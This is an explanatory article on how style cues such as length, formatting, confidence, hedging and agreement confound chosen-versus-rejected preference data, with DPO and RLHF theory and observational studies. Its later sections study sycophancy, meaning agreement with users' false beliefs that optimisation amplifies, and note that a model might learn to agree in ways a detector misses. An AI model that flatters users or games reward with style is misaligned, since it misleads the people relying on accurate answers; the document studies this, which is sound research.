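# Style Confounds in Chosen-versus-Rejected Language Model Responses

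## Preference pairs and how style becomes a confound

Developers turn a language model into a chat assistant partly by training it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training makes text like the chosen response more likely and text like the rejected response less likely. Ideally, the chosen response would differ from the rejected one only in being better. In practice, the two also differ in style cues, which are features of how a response is written: its length, its lists and bold text, its confidence or hedging, and its agreement with the user. A style cue is a style confound if it helps predict which response the labeller chose without making that response more correct. A model trained on such pairs can learn the cue as well as correctness, or instead of it.

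Suppose a user asks whether water boils at a higher or lower temperature on a high mountain. One response is "Lower. Air pressure drops with altitude, so at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C." The other is two hundred words long and wrong. Under a bold heading, it states that water "definitely" boils at a higher temperature because the air is thin and cold, then adds bullet points on pasta, tea and eggs, and a closing cooking tip. A labeller in a hurry picks the long response. The dataset records only the prompt, the two responses and the label, so it doesn't show whether the labeller believed the physics, liked the layout or stopped reading after the heading.

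### Who labels the pairs

Many labels come from paid annotators. To train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking yields a set of pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine. Two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and the team collected only one judgment for most comparisons. Since contractors disagreed on roughly one pair in four, something other than a clear difference in quality could decide many of the labels.

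Later projects tightened the procedure. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for Nvidia, with three to five annotators on each. They told annotators to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and that length should normally have no direct effect on the ranking. Annotators also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Words related to correctness appear in 49.4% of these justifications, words related to clarity and layout in 49.5%, and words related to length or detail in 31.2%. The last figure suggests that annotators were thinking about length, but it does not prove that they ignored the rule, since "detailed" can be praise for completeness and the guidelines allow annotators to break ties in favour of the shorter response.

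Members of the public also supply labels. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a website where a user types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, "tie" or "both are bad". By January 2024 the site had gathered around 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. These voters share no grading rubric. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar arena run by the French government, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

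An LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses, can replace the human annotator. GPT-4 labelled the widely used datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar. Using a model avoids the problem of hurried human readers, but style can still influence the choice. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. The judge's instructions also matter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) searched for values that would tilt a judge towards flattery and found that rubrics built on harmless-sounding values such as supportiveness and empathy can reward agreement over correction.

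### How the label reaches the model

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser). Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a win depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

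The sign $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of three points about 0.95. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the same formula to votes, with a score for each model instead of each response.

In the older of the two common methods, developers first train a reward model: a language model whose last layer outputs one number, the score, in place of text. Its parameters $\phi$ minimise the loss

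$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset of pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. The loss is small when chosen responses score well above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

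Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the assistant on the pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The score $s_\theta$ now comes from the assistant's own probabilities:

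$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the starting point. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that reference. The score $s_\theta$ serves as the reward, and it is positive when the model in training gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does.

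Both losses are a logistic function of the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states formally that preference data can identify differences in reward but not absolute values, because any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

The subtraction also combines every reason the chosen response won into one number and omits any explanation the annotator gave. Suppose a toy reward model scores a response as $a$ times its correctness plus $b$ times its polish, each either 0 or 1. In the mountain pair, the chosen response is polished and wrong and the rejected one is plain and right, so the gap is $b - a$. Training can lower the loss by raising the weight on polish or by cutting the weight on correctness, and gradient descent does both. In a well-labelled pair whose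 chosen response is right and polished and whose rejected response is neither, the gap is $a + b$, and an increase in $b$ lowers the loss exactly as much as an equal increase in $a$. Good labels alone therefore do not prevent the confound.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the DPO loss and show that a pair counts for more the more strongly the current model favours the rejected response. Once a model has come to favour correct answers, a mislabelled pair like the mountain one therefore affects it more than an ordinary pair does. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) work out theoretically how much weight on style remains at the end of training.

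### The style cues

Every one of the common cues has honest uses. The cases below are simple illustrations.

| Style cue | What it covers | Where it helps the reader | Where it only looks good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of characters, words or tokens | A proof in which the reader needs each step | A yes-or-no answer that restates the question and pads |
| Markdown | Bold text, headings, lists, tables | A table that sets four phone tariffs side by side | Bullets that cut a wrong argument into neat pieces |
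| Confident tone | Wording that signals certainty | "Yes, 97 is prime" | "Definitely" in front of a wrong date |
| Hedging | Wording that signals doubt or limits a claim | "Probably, but the trials were small", when they were | "Nobody can say", about a settled question |
| Agreement | Endorsement of the user's claim, preference or view of their own work | Confirmation of a correct calculation | Praise for a business plan whose sums are wrong |

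Length and markdown are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and bold text by double asterisks, and counts paragraph breaks and exclamation marks separately. These counts cannot distinguish the third column of the table from the fourth, however. Wang and colleagues have annotators judge verbosity against what the prompt asked for, so one response may be verbose while another with the same word count is not. The right length also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that a summary should be more concise than creative writing.

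Markdown counts as substance when the user asks for it. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, leaving out a table that the prompt calls for is a failure to follow instructions, which falls under correctness. Formatting can also be incidental to the task and still distinguish chosen from rejected responses, as it does in the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Wang and colleagues note that the chosen solutions in these pairs put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading. A reward model could score well there by detecting the box without checking any arithmetic, and adding more pairs with the same pattern would not separate the effect of formatting from that of correctness.

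*BiasReducer* (2026) defines confidence bias as a preference for assertive language even when confidence does not reflect correctness. This definition leaves room for confidence that matches the evidence, which is harmless. Hedging needs even more care because a hedge changes what a sentence asserts. "The bridge will hold" and "the bridge will probably hold" are different claims, so an editor who removes "probably" to make the style neutral may make a true sentence false. The HelpSteer3 guidelines accordingly favour responses that acknowledge uncertainty when a question has no definite answer.

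InstructGPT shows the opposite failure. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that the outcome could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved before giving the likely result, a destroyed pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction to reward epistemic humility may have led labellers to reward hedging in general, which the reward model then learned. They did not test this explanation, but it describes the same mechanism as the toy example, in an actual product.

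Agreement is often the right answer. Sycophancy is agreement with or flattery of the user at the expense of accuracy, so nobody can detect it from the response alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore grade both how far the response sides with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and whether the user's claim is valid, refuted, contested or impossible to check. They count agreement against a response only when the claim called for correction or qualification. This distinction matters because, in the human preference data they examined, the preference for agreement was modest and often strongest where the user was right.

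Even careful readers cannot observe qualities such as informativeness directly, so they infer them from visible cues, a process psychologists describe with the lens model. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies this model to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people first stated which qualities they valued in AI responses and then rated responses from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal language tracked the ratings of responses to the same prompt at least as closely as text-based measures of the stated qualities did, though those measures were crude. People who valued a quality did tend to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. This is consistent with readers rewarding quality as they perceive it and basing that perception partly on style.

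### A confound relative to a target

Whether a cue is a confound depends on what the label is supposed to measure. A bulleted list is a confound if the label is meant to measure correctness, because bullets don't make a statement truer, but it may be part of what the developer wants if the label is meant to measure readability. The HelpSteer3 guidelines count readable formatting towards clarity and clarity towards overall helpfulness, so a preference for the better-formatted of two correct answers is a sound label under those guidelines, but noise for anyone using it to measure correctness. Moya and colleagues explicitly call a feature spurious because it should not determine the model's behaviour, while granting that it may well influence annotators.

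A confounder is a variable that influences both the cue and the label, so the two can correlate even if neither causes the other. Model strength can be a confounder. If stronger models write answers that are both longer and more accurate, length will predict the winner even among labellers who care only about accuracy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a confounder on the labeller's side. Medical experts ask niche questions that get answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than lay users do, so expertise affects both the responses and the votes. A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Readability is a mediator when a list makes a response easier to follow and the labeller chooses it for that reason. Adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the cue's real effect on the label.

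"Style confound" is a looser term than "confounder" because it doesn't require a third variable. When bullets sway a labeller directly, they are a cause of the label, but they still undermine the inference that the chosen response is more correct.

An absolute label rates a single response or marks it right or wrong. HelpSteer3 annotators also gave absolute labels, using separate five-point scales for correctness and verbosity and a checkbox for incorrect information. A careful annotator would have ticked that box for the mountain answer despite its polished layout. Pairs remain popular because they are easier for people to judge. Chiang and colleagues chose votes over scores because thousands of strangers would not apply a grading scale the same way. Absolute scores don't remove the influence of style on their own. PRISM participants rated every response from 1 to 100, and those ratings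 also correlated with length and formatting.

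## Theory: why training on pairs rewards style

As in the toy reward model, a single pair can shift a model's weight towards correctness, polish or both. The finished model depends on where the weights settle after many thousands of pairs. Moya and colleagues derive where they settle for a simplified version of DPO. Their solution depends on how much the chosen responses exceed the rejected ones on each feature and how strongly the features vary together.

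### From the DPO loss to a weight on style

We represent each response by a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, consisting of causal features $\phi_c$, which determine how good the response is, and spurious features $\phi_s$, such as length or formatting, which do not. Training uses only the difference within a pair, $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$, which also splits into $\Delta\phi_c$ and $\Delta\phi_s$.

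The simplified model is log-linear: it gives a response a probability proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature and $\theta^\top\phi$ is the weighted sum. A real language model has no such fixed list of features, but this one has a solution on paper. In the DPO loss its normalising constants cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi)\big], \qquad \tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$$

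Here $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights from training. The loss is that of an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference of zero, it is also the loss of a linear reward model, so the result covers both training methods.

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi\Big]$$

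The factor in front of $\Delta\phi$, which gives misjudged pairs their extra weight, prevents an exact solution, so Moya and colleagues replace it with a straight line, $1-\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$. This is accurate while the margin $z = \beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ stays small: the error is below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. The gradient becomes

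$$\nabla\mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

Training comes to rest where the gradient is zero, which gives the central equation:

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

The vector $\mu$ gives the average difference between chosen and rejected responses on each feature. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the two responses in a pair differ on each feature, and whether differences on separate features tend to occur together. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of $\Delta\phi$ but leaves the product $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$ unchanged. So the labels affect $\mu$ but not $\Sigma$, which depends only on which responses the developer paired.

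### Two channels

Take one quality feature and one style feature, say length, and scale both so that their mean squared difference is 1. Write $\rho$ for the off-diagonal entry of $\Sigma$, which is positive when the longer response tends to be the better one. Solving the central equation for the weight on style gives

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

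Moya and colleagues call the contribution of $\mu_s$ mean spurious bias, meaning that chosen responses have more of the style cue on average. They call the contribution of $\rho\,\mu_c$ correlation leakage, meaning that style varies together with quality, so some of the weight meant for quality ends up on style. Their theorem states that if either $\mu_s$ or the correlation between style and quality is nonzero, the weight on style is "generically" nonzero too.

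Now set $\rho = 0.4$, so that $\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 1\end{bmatrix}$, and let the mean quality gap $\mu_c$ be 0.5. Three different style gaps give these weights, in units of $2/\beta$:

| Mean style gap $\mu_s$ | Weight on quality | Weight on style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.24 |

Better responses tend to be longer, so labellers who choose only on quality will also tend to choose longer responses, with an expected length gap of $\rho\,\mu_c = 0.2$. In the top row the actual gap is larger, and the regression fits the excess by giving length a positive weight. In the bottom row chosen responses are not longer than rejected ones despite their higher quality, which the regression can only fit by giving length a negative weight.

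A model trained on the bottom row would pick the shorter of two equally good answers. "Leakage" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since a positive correlation between style and quality lowers the style weight. For the same reason, balancing a dataset so that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length does not make the model neutral to length.

### The case where the channels cancel

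In the middle row, mean bias and leakage cancel exactly. The theorem excludes this case by stating that its result holds "generically", which the proof defines as outside a set of problem instances of measure zero. Exact cancellation would have probability zero if the entries of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ were drawn at random from a continuous range. In a real dataset, however, the labelling process relates $\mu$ to $\Sigma$, and one natural process relates them in a way that makes mean bias and leakage cancel exactly.

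Suppose annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model of quality alone. Let $d$ be the feature difference between responses A and B before anyone labels them, with parts $d_c$ and $d_s$. The annotator picks A with probability $\sigma(w\,d_c)$, where $w$ is the importance of quality. The labelled difference is then $d$ with that probability and $-d$ otherwise, so on average it is $(2\sigma(w\,d_c)-1)\,d$, or about $\tfrac{w}{2}\,d_c\,d$ when the gaps are small. Averaging over all pairs gives

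$$\mu_c \approx \frac{w}{2}, \qquad \mu_s \approx \frac{w}{2}\,\rho = \rho\,\mu_c$$

The numerator $\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c$ is zero, and so is the weight on style. The weight on quality is $w/\beta$, so the DPO score reproduces the annotators' scores. The middle row is this case with $w = 1$.

The cancellation also holds without the straight-line approximation. Here DPO fits a logistic regression to data generated by a logistic regression of the same form, so with unlimited data the exact loss also has its minimum at the annotators' true weights, with zero on style. A single pair whose winner is both correct and polished cannot separate the effects of the two features, but a large set of pairs can if the features do not always occur together.

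Moya and colleagues write in their discussion that the theory does not require annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry model, because it depends only on the statistics of feature differences. This is correct, and it makes the theorem very general. For the same reason, the theorem does not establish that annotators who judge quality alone will produce a model that rewards style, which would require some further failure.

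Their invariance assumption makes this harder to see. They assume that human preferences stay the same when the spurious features change and the causal ones are held fixed. Combined with Bradley-Terry labels and fully observed quality, this assumption gives the zero case. Yet just before stating it, they list annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses "at fixed content quality" as a source of spurious features. Such annotators violate the assumption. It makes more sense as a restatement of their definition of a spurious feature, which concerns how the model should behave, than as a description of the people who label the data.

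### What puts weight on style after all

The simplest cause is that annotators respond to style. If they pick A with probability $\sigma(w\,d_c + v\,d_s)$, the model recovers $v$ along with $w$. The top row of the table corresponds to annotators who give a unit of length about a quarter as much weight as a unit of quality. Several of the paper's simulations have this form. The paper describes the labels in its linear experiments as depending on the full feature difference, including style. In another test, quality and style are uncorrelated and the simulated annotator rewards both, so the style weight comes from the annotator's preference for style, not from leakage.

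Measuring quality imperfectly has the same effect, even with ideal annotators. Suppose that in the middle row the model measures quality with an error of variance 1, as large as the variance of quality itself. The upper-left entry of $\Sigma$ rises from 1 to 2, and everything else stays the same. The weight on quality falls from 0.50 to 0.23, and the weight on style rises from 0 to 0.11, almost as high as with the biased annotators. Length now helps predict the label because it carries information about quality that the noisy measurement lacks. This case probably matters most in practice, since a language model must estimate whether an answer is correct but can measure its length almost exactly.

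The paper's neural-network experiment has a similar setup. A hidden quality variable determines the simulated preferences. The causal features track quality with a noise scale of 1.0, while a shortcut feature tracks it with a noise scale of only 0.15. A fixed random network scrambles all the features before the model receives them. After ordinary training, accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they opposed it.

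A model of the wrong form can also reward style, even when every label is correct. Suppose the better response always wins and is always one unit longer, with a quality gap of 1 in half the pairs and 3 in the other half. Then $\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix}5 & 2\\ 2 & 1\end{bmatrix}$ and $\mu = (2, 1)$, and the central equation gives quality a weight of 0 and length a weight of 1. Each label shows only which response is better, not by how much, and length predicts it perfectly. The linear approximation is poor at the resulting margin of 2, so the exact weights are unreliable. But every gradient step on the exact loss still raises the weight on length, because the chosen response is always longer.

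Sometimes the pairs cannot separate a quality feature from the style feature. In the paper's small reward-learning experiment, one of the three kinds of comparison changes both features by the same amount, and the other two change neither. Any division of the weight between the two features fits the data equally well, and gradient descent from zero splits it evenly. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires $\Sigma$ to be invertible, but the case is a realistic danger when one model writes all the chosen responses and a weaker one writes all the rejected ones.

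Stopping training early can also leave some weight on style. At the start $\tilde\theta$ is zero and the gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, so the style weight grows whenever $\mu_s$ is positive. In the middle row, under small gradient steps, it rises to about 0.08 while the quality weight is at 0.31, then decays to zero as the quality weight continues to grow. Moya and colleagues ran a simulation close to this case, with correlated features and an annotator who judges quality alone. The style weight rose past its predicted value, then fell, but was still above that value after 15,000 steps. They attribute the excess to margins that had grown too large for the approximation to hold, though it could also mean that the decay was unfinished.

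### Why more data from the same source does not help

In all these cases except early stopping, the weight on style is part of the solution that training approaches as the dataset grows. Collecting more pairs in the same way makes the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ more precise but does not change their true values.

Moya and colleagues make this exact by dividing a model's shortfall in deployment into two terms. The estimation term comes from the finite sample, and its main part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs. The shift term is the gap between the weights that best fit the training pairs and the weights that would best fit the pairs met in deployment, and it doesn't depend on $n$ at all. If the quality statistics stay the same and only the style gap changes, from $\mu_s^{P}$ in training to $\mu_s^{Q}$ in deployment, the objective changes by approximately

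$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s\,\big(\mu_s^{Q} - \mu_s^{P}\big)$$

This is zero if the style gap does not change. By this measure, a model that relies on length does no worse as long as length keeps predicting quality in the same way. In the top row of the table, the average margin in favour of the chosen response is 0.52. It drops to 0.45 if the style gap falls from 0.3 to zero, and to 0.38 if the gap reverses to −0.3. The paper gives the example of a model trained on code where the correct solutions are the verbose ones. That model may later be given beginners' code that is verbose and wrong.

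The neural network loses much more accuracy. When the correlation between style and quality was reversed, it picked the better response in only about 25% of pairs, far below chance. Its accuracy stayed flat as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The theory does not strictly apply to such a network, so this plateau is evidence that the conclusion extends beyond linear models. Data of a different kind can reduce the weight because it changes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which is why Moya and colleagues propose training on ties.

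### How optimization amplifies a bias towards agreement

How the assistant writes depends on both the weight its reward model gives to style and how hard reinforcement learning pushes towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this second stage, reinforcement learning, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, focusing on agreement with the user. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the older, two-stage method.

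They begin with the policy, or distribution over responses, that solves the standard objective exactly. It reweights the base model's responses according to their reward:

$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\eta$ measures optimization pressure. It equals $1/\beta$ in the notation of DPO, so a small $\beta$ means high pressure. Consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if the response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the rate of agreement is then

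$$P_\eta(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\; e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z}$$

Optimization increases sycophancy exactly when agreement and exponentiated reward have a positive covariance among the base model's responses. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones. Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, so agreement rises if and only if $m_1 > m_0$. Under weak pressure (small $\eta$), agreement rises if agreeing responses have the higher mean reward. The same covariance condition applies to any bounded measure of a response, such as whether it contains bold text.

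The exponential can amplify a small bias. Suppose labellers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one in 55% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model then scores the agreeing response 0.2 points higher. If every agreeing response has that lead and the base model agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time, the optimized model agrees 23% of the time at $\eta = 1$, 65% at $\eta = 10$ and 93% at $\eta = 20$. The starting rate also matters. If the base model agreed only 0.1% of the time, the optimized model would still agree less than 1% of the time at $\eta = 10$. Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude that there is little to amplify when the base model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

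Because of the exponential, a few responses with very high rewards can also outweigh a lower average. Suppose every correcting response scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score −1 and the other 10% score 2. Agreeing responses score lower on average, and at $\eta = 0.5$ agreement falls from 20% to 17%. At $\eta = 2$ it rises to 58%, because the few high-scoring responses now get much more weight. A developer who checked only average rewards, or tested only under light optimization, would miss this. Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. In that setting, a larger $N$ corresponds to a larger $\eta$.

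### Where the reward gap comes from

The second half of their analysis traces the gap in mean reward to the labels. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting response, can create this gap. The analysis averages the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing response over the mixed pairs that the base model would generate. If a Bradley-Terry model can represent the labellers' preferences exactly, the gap is positive exactly when this average is positive.

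The average log-odds can be negative even when agreement gets most of the votes. If labellers prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, agreement gets 54% of the votes and the average log-odds is slightly negative. If the model cannot represent the preferences exactly, the average guarantees a gap only if it exceeds a threshold that grows with the model's error.

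This way of rewarding style differs from leakage because the reward model here has unlimited data and fits the labels perfectly. It has learned exactly what labellers prefer, so the problem is the preference itself. The statistic does not identify the reason for that preference. Labellers may choose agreeing responses for their agreement, or because the base model happens to write them more fluently, and the reward gap is the same either way.

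Shapira and colleagues consider two explanations for why labellers prefer responses that agree with the user. Labellers may favour the response that feels more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as on Chatbot Arena. They do not test this conjecture.

The researchers also tested the link between reward and behaviour. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing $N$ in best-of-$N$ selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on prompts where the correcting responses had the higher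 average reward. The second group was larger, so optimization does not amplify sycophancy everywhere. The 30 to 40% figure also comes from an artificially balanced sample, because the researchers instructed the model to agree or to correct, whereas the theorem concerns responses in the proportions the base model would produce.

### The smallest correction

If the labels cannot be repaired, the reward can be. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base model does and otherwise stays as close as possible to the normal RLHF result. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that ordinary RLHF produces it if the developer first subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response to such a prompt:

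$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda^\star(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda^\star(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the example with a constant lead of 0.2 points, the penalty is 0.2 at every level of pressure, and agreement stays at 20%. In the example with rare high scorers, the penalty is zero at $\eta = 0.5$, where agreement falls even without one, and 0.86 at $\eta = 2$. The penalty is the same for every agreeing response to a given prompt, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing responses or among correcting ones. Whatever else the reward model has learned about good answers still applies within each group.

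Finding a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one shared penalty that holds agreement to the base model's average rate. Neither version removes the base model's existing sycophancy.

Both versions also need a detector that identifies when the user's belief is false and when a response endorses it. Users often imply a belief by how they frame a question, and soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality. An assistant optimized against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They did not train a model with the correction to measure how much of RLHF's benefit remains.

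## Observational studies: how chosen and rejected responses differ

In the theory, the weight that training puts on a style cue depends on how much more of the cue chosen responses have on average than rejected ones, and on how closely the cue varies with quality. Researchers can measure the average difference in any published preference dataset, but most of these datasets lack the measure of quality needed to estimate the second factor. It is therefore easier to show that chosen responses have more of a cue than to show why.

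### Length

An early study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found that the longer response was the chosen one in 56 to 63% of pairs across open datasets, according to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Singhal and colleagues studied datasets whose labels came from different sources. For WebGPT, people compared about 19,600 pairs of long answers to open questions. The Stack dataset contains answers to technical questions from StackExchange sites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. For RLCD, a language model writes both responses under different instructions, and the instructions determine which one counts as chosen.

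Always picking the longer response would therefore do somewhat better than chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 56% and 63% correspond to score differences of 0.24 and 0.53 points. In RLCD, no reader chose between the responses, so a length gap must come from how the developers generated the pairs.

The more recent *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found almost no difference in length between chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two replies in a conversation with an assistant. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of 16 characters, or just under three words. The medians were 739 and 716. Most pairs differed very little in length, and a few differed a lot.

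The sample pairs that Oprea and Bâra print contain the whole conversation, and the two versions are identical up to the last reply. If the length counts also cover the whole conversation, the shared text does not affect the 16-character difference but makes it look proportionally smaller. Sixteen characters are 1.7% of a 940-character conversation but 8% of a 200-character reply. HH-RLHF also contains pairs that crowdworkers labelled for harmlessness, where a short refusal may be the best reply, so opposite length preferences could partly cancel in the average.

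A feature can help predict which response is chosen even if its average barely differs between chosen and rejected responses. Oprea and Bâra added simple features to a reward model that reads the text. Adding length alone raised the share of pairs the model ordered correctly from 72% to 75%, and adding a refusal indicator alone raised it to 74%. Adding both, along with toxicity and similarity to the prompt, raised it to 83%. Yet refusal rates were nearly the same in chosen and rejected responses, at 72 to 73%. One explanation is that refusals are preferred when the request is dangerous but not when it is harmless. These rates are implausibly high, though, so the indicator probably flags many responses that aren't refusals. Positive sentiment and polite wording had almost no correlation with being chosen (0.017 and −0.007).

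### Ratings of responses to the same prompt

PRISM allows a finer analysis because participants rated answers from up to four models to the same opening prompt. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these responses, from 7,978 conversations that took place in late 2023. In half of the conversations, the best and worst ratings were at least 52 points apart on the 100-point scale. The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each response and fitted the regression

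$$s = a_c + \sum_{k=1}^{12} b_k x_k + g_m + h_p + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the rating and $x_k$ is the amount of feature $k$. The constant $a_c$ captures everything the responses in a conversation share, such as a difficult prompt or a generous rater. The constants $g_m$ and $h_p$ capture the effects of the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Including $g_m$ removes one confounder, because a model that is both better and wordier on average no longer inflates the coefficient on length. Each $b_k$ is the number of rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in feature $k$, when the other features are equal.

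| Feature | Measure | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | +5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning between response and prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusal or disclaimer | Phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, repetition and invented dialogue | +1.58 |
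| Similarity to the rater | Similarity in meaning to the rater's self-description | +0.83 |
| Viewpoint markers | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | +0.65 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | Score from a sentiment program | +0.19 |
| Validation phrases | Phrases such as "great question" | +0.09 |
| Lexical diversity | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
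| Caution markers | Phrases such as "be careful" | +0.05 |

The standard error is 0.31 for length and about 0.2 for relevance, refusals, lists and coherence, so these five coefficients are very unlikely to be due to chance. The model and the screen position account for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the twelve features raises this to 25.6%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

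The responses were short, with a median of 57 words, and a length cap cut off 12.9% of them mid-sentence. The length coefficient therefore describes a preference for fuller answers over very brief ones, and it may not hold for current assistants that write several hundred words. The length effect was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it grew with prompt length. In later turns, where participants compared two samples from the same model, longer responses still received higher ratings, but the coefficient was only 1.84.

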